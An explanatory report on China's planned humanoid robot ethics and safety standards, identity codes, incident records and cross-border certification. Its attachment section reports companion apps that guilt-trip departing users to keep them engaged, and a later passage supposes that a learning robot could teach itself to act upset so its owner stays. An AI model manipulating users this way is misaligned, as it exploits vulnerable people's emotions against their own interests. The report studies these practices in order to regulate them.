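A manufacturer can use a humanoid's data on its owner's moods to comfort the owner, or to keep her talking when she wants to stop. The mandatory ethics standard that MIIT proposed in December 2026 would limit such emotional influence, and the Ministry of Science and Technology's guidelines of 30 November already advise researchers on it. Neither document is currently binding on manufacturers.

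### The five interaction rules

According to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026), the planned standard is meant for humanoids used close to people, for example to look after children or older people or to serve the public. MIIT considers that existing standards overlook features peculiar to humanoids, including simulated emotion and human-like interaction. Stan reports that all nine planned mandatory standards are for humanoids. Besides the standards on ethics, mechanical safety and electrical safety, MIIT plans one each on whole-machine management, data recording, cryptography, sensitive personal information, chargers, and electromagnetic compatibility (whether the robot and nearby electronics disturb each other). The ethics standard is the only one whose subject clearly includes emotional influence.

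周 and 张 list five rules on interaction but give no thresholds or test methods. The table suggests how a designer and an inspector could apply each rule, and what the drafters still have to define.

| Planned rule | What a designer would have to build | What an inspector could measure | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reminding people, while the robot is on, that it is a robot | A permanent light or symbol, plus a spoken notice | Visibility from every side, loudness, whether a user or an update can disable it | How often to repeat a spoken notice |
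| Limit excessive emotional companionship | A record of conversations and a limit on their length or content | Minutes a day, share of conversations that the robot starts | "Excessive" |
| Get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact | A list of intimate contacts, a question, and a way to withdraw consent | Contacts after silence or an unclear answer, time to let go after a "no" | "Intimate" |
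| Provide a one-touch switch for emotional modes | A control that leaves balance, warnings and emergency calls working | Time to take effect, behaviour afterwards, whether the setting survives a restart | Which behaviours count as emotional |
| Do not induce emotional dependence | Training and filters that prevent guilt-tripping and similar tactics | Share of manipulative replies in scripted conversations | "Dependence", and what counts as inducing it |

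All five rules apply to the robot and do not prohibit users from becoming fond of one, although the headline of The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) suggests a rule about users' feelings.

The form of the reminder that the robot is a machine matters, even though this looks like the easiest rule to meet. A robot that announced it every ten minutes would do so 84 times in a 14-hour day, and its owner would soon stop listening. A light on the chest gives a constant reminder, but a blind person cannot see it. A standard could require a permanent visible mark, a spoken notice at the start of each conversation, and a truthful answer whenever somebody asks. An inspector could test the last requirement by asking "Are you a person?" in a hundred different ways and counting the wrong answers.

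Confirming intimate contact is harder because care involves frequent touch. Helping a man wash may take dozens of touches, and asking before each one would make the task unbearable. He could instead agree to the whole wash and stop it at any moment with a word or a push. The standard would also need an exception for emergencies, since a man who has fainted cannot confirm anything. Force limits do not replace this rule, because even a gentle touch can be unwelcome.

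The one-touch switch depends on the robot having an emotional mode separate from the rest of its software. In a robot that runs on a large language model, the emotional behaviour may be spread across its tone of voice, facial expressions, use of pet names, memory of past conversations and tendency to start new ones. The manufacturer would have to build and test a neutral version as well. After somebody presses the switch, the robot should still detect when its owner is in distress and call for help. The standard also has to specify who may press the switch. If a daughter turns off the emotional mode on a visit, her father may feel that she has taken away a friend.

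Fairness appears in the summary by 周 and 张 only as a heading, "social fairness". One likely subject is whether the robot works equally well for everyone. If it understands 97% of commands in standard Mandarin but 85% in a regional dialect, a user who gives 20 commands a day is misunderstood 0.6 times a day in Mandarin and three times a day in the dialect, which is dangerous when the command is "stop". An inspector could test the same commands with speakers of different ages, accents and disabilities, and the standard could set a minimum for the group with the worst result. Price is another possible subject. Li Tao of Nankai University told Liu that the science ministry's principle of inclusiveness is meant to keep differences in robots' cost and ability from worsening existing inequality. A product standard can do little about that, and expensive tests could raise prices.

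### The science ministry's guidelines

The guidelines of 30 November apply to intelligent robots of any shape. A robot should carry a prominent, easily recognisable mark identifying it as a robot. It must not hide that it isn't human or deliberately imitate a human identity in a way that misleads people, Wen reports. The last condition would allow a robot with a face and a human voice, as long as people can tell it is a robot. A robot that answers the intercom in a natural voice would have to identify itself aloud, because the visitor downstairs cannot see the mark.

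Gao Xuesong, a researcher at the Haihe Laboratory in Tianjin, told Liu that people can choose how to interact with a robot only once they know it is a robot. Disclosure corrects a false belief but does little about attachment. Users of companion chatbots usually know they are talking to software, and some still become attached.

The guidelines therefore add special requirements for two overlapping groups of projects. Developers of robots for children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups should carry out a dedicated risk assessment and design in protection against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. For robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term company, developers should:

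- assess the risks of emotional attachment, dependence on the relationship and difficulty in leaving it;
- provide a way to leave an interaction and a way to end the relationship;
- not make longer use or stronger attachment a goal of optimisation.

The last requirement applies earlier in development than the planned product standard. If a company tries two personalities on a thousand users each and keeps the one that people talk to for longer, it has optimised for longer use, even if no engineer intended to create attachment. An inspector who examines only the finished robot could not detect this, but an auditor could by reading the company's records of which measures it used to choose between versions. Under the guidelines, researchers should also describe their results accurately and without exaggeration, according to Liu. An advertisement promising that a robot will "love" its owner would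 be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

China's general ethical norms for AI from 2021, *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, already gave people the right to leave an interaction with an AI system at any time. The new guidelines extend this right from a single conversation to a relationship that may have lasted for years.

The guidelines are for reference, but two sets of rules on ethics review may apply to a companion robot. The 2023 trial measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, require a review of research that tests, surveys or observes human participants. They also require companies working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs reports that the government-led expert review for high-risk AI projects covers those affecting "psychological behavior". This could plausibly include a project to develop a robot that relieves loneliness.

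### Evidence on attachment

The best recent evidence comes from chatbots, which have far more users than humanoids. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a version of ChatGPT. The trial assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

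People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. They did assign voice or text and the type of conversation, with mixed results. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. A rule that made robots less personal could therefore increase dependence.

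There is also evidence that AI companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The longest study lasted a week, which is too short for lasting dependence to appear.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a second study by De Freitas and colleagues, bears more directly on the ban on inducing dependence. It examined 1,200 replies that six companion apps gave to users who said goodbye. In five of the apps, between 13.5% and 59% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used none. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies made people engage more after saying goodbye, in some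 cases 14 times as much as the comparison group. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. The study measured how long people stayed but did not follow them for months to see whether they became dependent.

Evidence on physical robots is thinner. New York State's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, reduced loneliness among its older users by 95%. The figure came from users' own reports, and there was no comparison group, so some or all of the reduction may have come from the attention users received by joining the programme. A humanoid that can hold a user's hand may produce stronger attachment than a tabletop device or an app, but none of these studies tested one.

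*超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a 2026 report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues from Fudan University, describes a 36-year-old American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. One case cannot show how often such harm happens, but it is a reason for a companion robot to recognise a crisis and bring in a person.

Together, the studies support a ban on manipulative tactics better than a limit on time spent with the robot. They give almost no guidance on how many minutes with a robot are too many for an older person in China.

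### What "excessive" and "dependence" could mean

A time limit would be the simplest threshold. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. An inspector can check such a limit with a clock, but it applies equally to two hours of physiotherapy exercises and two hours of being told that nobody else understands you.

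A questionnaire like those in the chatbot trial comes closer to measuring what the rule is meant to prevent, such as users feeling anxious without the robot or giving up seeing friends. But the result also depends on the user, so the same model could pass with sociable volunteers and fail with recently bereaved ones. The manufacturer would also have to run the trial for months, while a humanoid model may stay competitive for only a year or two.

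The third option is to test the robot's behavior. A laboratory could write 200 goodbyes, from "I'm going to bed" to "I'm meeting my sister", and have two trained people judge whether each reply is manipulative without knowing which company made the robot. If none of the 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate is probably below 1.5% (at 95% confidence). If a robot's rate were 13.5%, the lowest of the five manipulative apps, a test with only 20 goodbyes would still find at least one manipulative reply about 94% of the time. Goodbyes alone would not reveal whether a robot becomes manipulative after months of conversation, so the script should also include a long simulated history with the user.

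The robot's conduct is the most practical basis for a mandatory rule, because the manufacturer controls it and a laboratory can repeat the test. A questionnaire could then be used to monitor robots after sale. If many users became dependent on a model that had passed the conduct test, the authorities would have a reason to investigate.

### A companion for a woman living alone

Suppose a company develops a humanoid robot for people like an 82-year-old widow who lives alone. The robot fetches things, reminds her to take her tablets and talks to her in the evening.

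The science ministry's guidelines apply first, during development. She belongs to a vulnerable group and the robot is meant for long-term company, so both sets of special requirements are relevant. The company should assess the risk that users will become attached to the robot, and a trial with older volunteers would need an ethics review. The company should choose between versions of the software using measures such as whether users feel less lonely and see other people at least as often as before, rather than how long they talk to the robot.

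It also needs a plan for ending the relationship. When the US company Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it warned that its children's companion robot, Moxie, would probably stop working because the robot relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to their children. For the widow, a good plan might include several weeks' notice, a basic mode that works without the company's servers, and a call to her family.

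If the planned standard comes into force in its present form, it would apply to the finished product. A mark on the robot's chest and a short notice each morning would remind the user that it is a machine. The robot would ask before helping her out of the bath. It would have a button that makes it speak neutrally, and it would not be allowed to say that it will be sad if she goes out.

After six months, the user talks to the robot for 90 minutes every evening and looks forward to it. She used to see friends four times a fortnight and now sees them once, but a two-hour limit would never take effect. Her neighbour, who cannot leave his flat, talks to the same model for three hours without a break. The limit would interrupt him, although he is doing better than before and has started phoning his sister again because the robot suggested it.

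A robot that provided no emotional companionship would avoid the problem but fail to do what she bought it for. The company could let the robot be warm while making it easy for her to turn to other people. It might ask about her friends, offer to call one, or end a conversation when it is time for her card game. If she has stopped going out for a month, it could suggest that her daughter visit, if she has agreed to this beforehand. This is also a compromise, because the robot would intrude on her privacy by watching her social life and reporting on it. She may also have stopped seeing her friends because she no longer likes them.

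A widow's son might ask the company to give her robot his late father's voice. She knows her husband is dead, so the voice would not necessarily mislead her about what the robot is, and the guidelines' ban on misleading imitation might not apply. The rules against emotional manipulation and induced dependence are a better reason to refuse. The internet regulator's 2025 draft was clearer and would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives.

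### ISO 13482, BS 8611 and the IEEE 7000 series

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, would cover much of the widow's robot but hardly any of its emotional influence on her. The 2014 edition treats mental stress from using a robot as a hazard, but has no requirements on deception, emotional manipulation or attachment. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still make its owner feel guilty whenever she goes out.

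The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, fills part of this gap. It extends risk assessment to ethical harm, including damage to psychological wellbeing and to society. The ethical hazards it lists include deception, unnecessary human likeness and addiction to a robot. It recommends that designers make it clear that the robot is a machine, and use human likeness only for limited and socially accepted purposes. Because these are recommendations, a manufacturer that ignores them cannot be found non-compliant.

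Three standards in the IEEE 7000 series cover related subjects, and all of them are voluntary:

- IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for identifying the values of the people a system affects and turning them into design requirements.
- IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so that a buyer can specify how much a system must reveal about itself.
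- IEEE 7014 (2024) deals with emulated empathy, meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions.

IEEE 7014 is the closest to China's planned rules, but it guides how an organisation designs and uses systems that emulate empathy, and it sets no maximum for attachment. China's proposal is unusual because it would turn similar concerns into compulsory product features, such as a switch. The drafters could base their definitions on the hazards in BS 8611 and the description of emulated empathy in IEEE 7014.

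### Whether the rules should be binding

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues argue that ethical principles are inherently weaker than law because they aren't binding. Governments and engineers try to overcome this by writing the principles into law, institutions and code. This matters for companion robots because the study of goodbyes found that manipulative replies kept users talking, so a company that gave them up voluntarily could lose business to one that did not. A binding rule removes that disadvantage. It also protects people, such as children and people with dementia, who cannot be expected to compare the conversational tactics of different models before buying one.

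The same report contains the main objections. One is that strict rules may stifle innovation, which is why some legal scholars prefer more flexible legislation. Another is that emotional risk builds up gradually between a person and an AI system and changes the person, so regulators cannot assign it a probability as they would to brake failure. If that is right, a numerical limit on dependence would give false precision. Manufacturers might also add a light and a switch and pass inspection without changing their business model. A vague ban could make cautious companies remove warmth altogether, depriving lonely people of help the robots would have given.

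These objections apply mainly to rules on "excessive" companionship and on dependence as an outcome. They are much weaker against requirements for a visible mark, a working switch or a question before intimate contact, or a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye. Meeting these requirements costs little compared with the price of a humanoid, and a laboratory can test for them. It would make sense to write them into the mandatory standard now and leave limits on how much company a robot provides to voluntary guidance until longer trials with physical robots have been done.

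Yang Qingfeng took a similar middle position in Xinmin Weekly (2025). He favoured fixed basic rules on how far humanoids may interact with people, but wanted to leave the robots room to learn without supervision. These two aims can conflict, since a robot that keeps learning from its owner may learn on its own to act upset because this keeps the owner from leaving. The conduct tests would then have to be repeated on robots that people have used for some time.

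China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that by July 2026, industry experts and regulators were calling for clear ethical boundaries for companion robots. Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They will therefore have a say in how narrowly it defines dependence.

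## Identity codes, incident records and selling across borders

A limit on speed or emotional manipulation has little effect if nobody can tell which robot broke it, who last changed its software, or whether other robots of the same model have broken it too. MIIT/TC8 started with the first problem by launching a platform on 22 May 2026 that gives each humanoid a unique identity code, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). The committee also plans an incident database and safety conditions for market access, but has announced no dates for either.

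### What the code and the platform record

The identity code has 29 characters. Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute explained its four parts in Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country of origin |
| 3–6 | Manufacturer |
| 7–12 | Product model and its technical specifications |
| 13–29 | The individual robot |

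A passer-by can scan the code with a phone to see the robot's maker, model and production date. The code doesn't identify the owner or operator. Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid that reportedly startled people in Macau in March before police took it away. Police could have used such a code to find out who built the robot, but not who had sent it into the street.

Anything not in the ID code itself has to be in the platform's records. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) lists the stages the platform covers, from research and manufacturing through market approval, sales and maintenance to recycling. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* also describes a live record of joint wear, battery condition and working environment, which the official accounts do not confirm.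 A live record would raise more privacy concerns than a maintenance history, because it needs a steady flow of data from the robot rather than an entry at each repair.

A specification released with the platform sets rules for each stage. People's Daily Online's *人形机器人有了“身份证”* (2026) and Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describe the main ones:

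- Manufacturers control quality throughout production and recall robots when they discover a common defect.
- Every humanoid sold or used in China is on file in the product information system.
- A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, links the code to the robot again and retests it.
- Before recycling, somebody erases the stored data and removes all links to accounts. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

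The repair rule is the most useful for physical safety, since a new knee motor can change how a robot walks and falls. A software update can change its behaviour just as much, but neither account mentions retesting the robot after an update.

By early June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, from more than 100 companies. An article printed beside Yang's interview on 14 August gave the same total, so either registration had slowed or the figure was out of date. Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, so the total probably includes robots from other years or codes issued before sale.

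### Registration is voluntary today

A company can still sell a humanoid in China without an identity code, unless a contract requires one. Guangming Daily reported in June that only group standards existed so far, and an association issues these for its members or for anyone who chooses to use them. The specification's legal status therefore does not support Xinhua's description of a strict rule of "no code, no market access", or the statement in CGTN (2026) that every robot must have a code. Contracts requiring a code may become common, because more than 30 leading makers and several cities, including Beijing and Wuhan, have signed agreements to promote the scheme.

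The government intends to make the code compulsory. Guangming Daily reports that drafters are working on mandatory national standards and industry standards at the same time. According to Xinhua, MIIT's August draft guideline would standardise how identifiers are defined, coded and read. Of the nine mandatory standards proposed in December, those Stan lists on whole-machine management, data recording and cryptography are the most likely to contain such rules. All nine are still proposals. If they were approved in early 2027 and then took 18 months, as the October standards on technical requirements did, they would appear in mid-2028.

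The specification requires a code that nobody can alter, which a printed label cannot guarantee. Anyone can photograph the label of a registered robot and stick a copy on another. A more secure design would work as follows:

1. The factory puts a secret key in a protected chip inside the robot and registers a matching public key with the code.
2. An inspector's phone sends the robot a random number.
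3. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
4. The platform checks the signature against the public key.

A copied label would fail this check because the copy does not include the key. The method works only if every robot has its own key, unlike the Unitree models that shared a key. A mandatory standard would also have to cover chip replacement, or a repair that swaps the chip could give a defective robot a clean history.

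### The incident database and market access

Yin Chengxin told Yang that MIIT/TC8's next steps would be to set up a traceability mechanism, build an accident database and create a market-access system centred on "built-in safety". He did not specify which accidents companies would have to report, who could read the reports, or what evidence of built-in safety a manufacturer would need.

A database could provide evidence that no laboratory can. For example, confirming a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation without one. If the 28,000 registered robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would reach that total in about 20 days. But they are divided among some 200 models, and a model with the average 140 robots would need almost 11 years. The database would therefore be much more useful if it recorded which motors, batteries and software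 versions different models share.

An incident record also needs the number of hours each model has worked. A model with ten accidents has a lower accident rate than one with two if it has worked a hundred times as long. If reporting is voluntary, the most careful company could appear to have the most dangerous robots because it reports more of its accidents.

The Next Web notes that the United States and Europe have no equivalent register of humanoids. Both do require reports of some accidents. US employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. In the European Union, manufacturers must report serious accidents caused by consumer products. These rules cover many kinds of product and workplace, so the reports may not include the robot's software version.

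China could build on its existing certification schemes to regulate market access. The Ministry of Commerce's *出口商品技术指南——机器人* (2026), an export guide published in March, describes two. China Compulsory Certification (CCC) applies to some robot products, which cannot be sold or imported without it. The China Robot certification (CR) is voluntary and covers safety and electromagnetic compatibility, with further assessment of reliability, functional safety and information security. The government could add humanoids to the compulsory list once there are mandatory standards for them, because until then there would be no agreed criteria for passing.

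### Tracing responsibility for one injury

Xie Shaofeng, who chairs MIIT/TC8, justified the platform on the grounds that it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. With a humanoid, there are usually more than two parties that could be at fault. Chen, Yuan and Li, in a later article in their series for Han Kun, list the maker, the model company, the cloud provider, the integrator and the customer, each of whom may understand only part of the system.

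Suppose a humanoid in a warehouse walks into a worker who is kneeling to tape a box, and breaks her wrist. Investigators find four contributing causes.

| Party | What it did | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sold a robot whose speed limit near people anyone could switch off | Design files and risk assessment |
| Model supplier | Sent an update that recognises kneeling people less well | Model versions and test results |
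| Integrator | Switched off the limit because the robot kept slowing down | Log of settings |
| Operator | Extended the robot's route into the packing aisle | Site map and work orders |

Chen, Yuan and Li argue that responsibility should depend on actual control, meaning who chose the model, set the permissions, decided where the robot works and could stop it. On this view, the maker should not have to repair a model it cannot update, and the integrator should answer for removing the limit. The contract between the companies may settle who reimburses whom, but it cannot remove liability that the law imposes. China's Civil Code lets a person injured by a defective product claim from either the producer or the seller, so if the robot was defective, the worker does not have to work out each company's share of responsibility first. If the robot met every requirement when it left the factory,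 her claim against the maker would be weaker, and the conduct of the integrator and operator would matter more.

The identity code would quickly show which robot hit her and who built it, but not any of the four causes. To trace those, the companies need matching records of software versions, permissions and commands. The lawyers advise them to agree before deployment on what each will keep, in what format and for how long. They also warn against logging everything, since the logs may contain personal data and trade secrets.

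### A record of the product or an assessment of the application

According to Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, the specification applies to manufacturers, service providers, sellers, users and recyclers. An integrator could count as a service provider, but the published rules cover the robot and its parts, not the place where it works. ISO 10218-2 starts from the finished application because the load, tool and surroundings affect the danger. In the warehouse, an integrator following that standard would have had to assess the effect of switching off the limit, and somebody would have had to repeat the assessment when the route changed.

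According to the commerce ministry's guide, the US version, R15.06-2025, adds a part for users to the parts for makers and integrators. The user part covers operation, maintenance, training and continued risk assessment. It would therefore address the operator's decision to extend the route, which a product record would not include.

The guide lists GB 11291.2-2013, a mandatory standard on industrial robot systems and their integration that is identical to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, so China has not rejected this approach. The new humanoid documents mainly cover the product, which suits homes, where there is no integrator. For factories, China needs to cover both the product and its integration, and the simplest solution would be for the platform to record each approved application alongside the robot's identity code.

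### What a Chinese maker must do to sell in the European Union

A Chinese code or certificate does not give access to the EU market. The maker, or an importer acting with it, has to meet EU law and apply the CE mark. The commerce ministry's guide sets out the steps:

1. Identify the laws and standards that apply.
2. Assess the risks, using ISO 12100.
3. Choose the route for proving conformity. Some products need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, while for others the manufacturer's own assessment is enough.
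4. Test the robot and correct any failures.
5. Compile the technical file and sign the EU declaration of conformity.
6. Put the CE mark on the robot, at least 5 mm high, with the maker's name and address.

The guide gives collaborative robots as an example of products that need a notified body, but the new Machinery Regulation does not list them. A humanoid with a conventional speed limiter could therefore avoid compulsory outside assessment under that regulation, but one that relied on a self-evolving learning system to protect people would need it.

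Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, the risk assessment is the hardest step for a balancing humanoid. Other EU laws cover radio equipment, batteries, hazardous substances, cybersecurity and personal data. The guide expects many service robots to count as high-risk under the AI Act, especially if they recognise faces or emotions. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a faulty update can lead to a claim even if the hardware is sound.

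### What a Chinese maker must do to sell in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the CE mark for robots. A humanoid with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth needs Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certification, and a medical robot may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. OSHA enforces employers' duties to their workers. Buyers commonly ask for compliance with R15.06 and a test mark from a recognised laboratory such as UL.

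The guide calls certification to R15.06 "mandatory", which is too strong. It states elsewhere that all American National Standards are voluntary, although regulators increasingly refer to them. A manufacturer may have little choice in practice if no factory will buy an uncertified robot, but that pressure comes from customers, insurers and employers' legal duties.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than mechanical safety. A US Justice Department rule issued in December 2024 prohibits or restricts transactions that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, including biometric, health and precise location data. A household humanoid that sends video to engineers in Shenzhen could easily fall under it. In California, consumers can claim $100 to $750 each after certain data breaches, so a breach affecting 10,000 owners could cost $1 million to $7.5 million. The US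 Commerce Department also opened an investigation in September 2025 into whether robot imports threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs however safe the robots are.

Chen, Yuan and Li point out that China's export controls can cover software, model weights and remote debugging as well as the robot itself. A manufacturer may therefore need a Chinese licence to send a controlled update to a robot it has already delivered abroad.

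### What a foreign maker would face in China

A foreign maker faces no mandatory standard specific to humanoids yet, but it would have to check whether its robot needs CCC, whether GB 11291 applies to the robot's use in a factory, and which rules on radio equipment and data it must meet. If engineers abroad can view recordings made in China, the company may also need a legal route for exporting the data.

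The life-cycle specification covers all humanoids sold or used in China, including imports, and the code has a field for the country of origin. If the code becomes compulsory, a foreign company will probably have to register each robot on a platform led by a committee that includes its Chinese competitors. How much technical detail the company must submit, and who can see it, would then matter as much as the code.

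### Mutual recognition

China appears to have no mutual recognition of humanoid certificates or identity codes with the EU or the United States. According to the guide, there is no unified global certification, and exporters must prepare for each market separately. Yu told Xinhua that the identity scheme lays the technical groundwork for international mutual recognition.

Under the IECEE CB scheme for electrical equipment, a laboratory in one country can issue a safety report that certification bodies in other countries accept. China and South Korea accept each other's reports within the scheme's scope and can inspect factories on each other's behalf. This saves a manufacturer from repeating an insulation test, but it does not help with falls or contact force, because countries have not yet agreed on tests for them.

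### China's part in international standards

China sells most of the world's humanoids but does not lead the main international work on their safety. The commerce ministry's guide lists the 15 working groups of ISO's robotics committee as of December 2025, and none had a Chinese leader. US experts led five, including all three on the safety of industrial and mobile robots and another on requirements common to industrial and service robots. Japanese experts led four, and a British expert led the group on service robot safety.

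Chinese experts have had more influence on performance standards, such as ISO 18646-5 on legged robots. They could also gain influence over data standards. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* records a new ISO working group on datasets, whose first project began in January 2026. ISO describes a framework that covers datasets for legged and wheeled humanoids from planning to disposal, with requirements on quality, security and privacy. Neither organisation's entry names the country leading the project, but it fits China's priorities closely. Yin named datasets and life-cycle management as areas where the committee wants to turn Chinese technology and experience into standards.

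He said the committee plans to take part in international standards and lead some of them, with the wider aim of making "Chinese solutions" an international consensus. Other countries with strong industries do the same, and a Chinese proposal still needs support from other national bodies to become an ISO standard. Outside ISO, drafting of *Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence* began in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). The guidelines' subjects include functional safety and ethics. Despite the title, they do not have the standing of an ISO standard.

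IEC, the electrical counterpart of ISO, has a smaller role. The guide lists only a few IEC robot standards, but IEC has a committee on robots for the electricity industry, which could become relevant to China's plans for humanoids in substations.

There is good evidence that Chinese and international standards are converging for older types of robots. China has adopted the ISO texts on industrial, collaborative and personal care robots without technical changes, and is preparing its version of ISO 18646-5 alongside the international one. The guide divides Chinese robot standards into 14 technical areas. Five of these, including safety and performance, largely match ISO's work. China developed its own standards in the other nine, which include reliability and maintenance.

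China's requirements differ from those abroad partly because of timing. In March 2026 its mandatory standards for industrial robots still followed the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, while the United States had adopted the 2025 edition. A revision could close that gap. The identity code and the planned rules on emotional influence reflect differences in policy, but exporters can probably handle them with an extra registration and a different software setting. Differing rules on falls could be more expensive, because a manufacturer may have to design and test two versions of the same robot if China's mechanical standard and ISO 25785-1 require different responses to an emergency stop. MIIT's drafters can still avoid this, since neither text is final.
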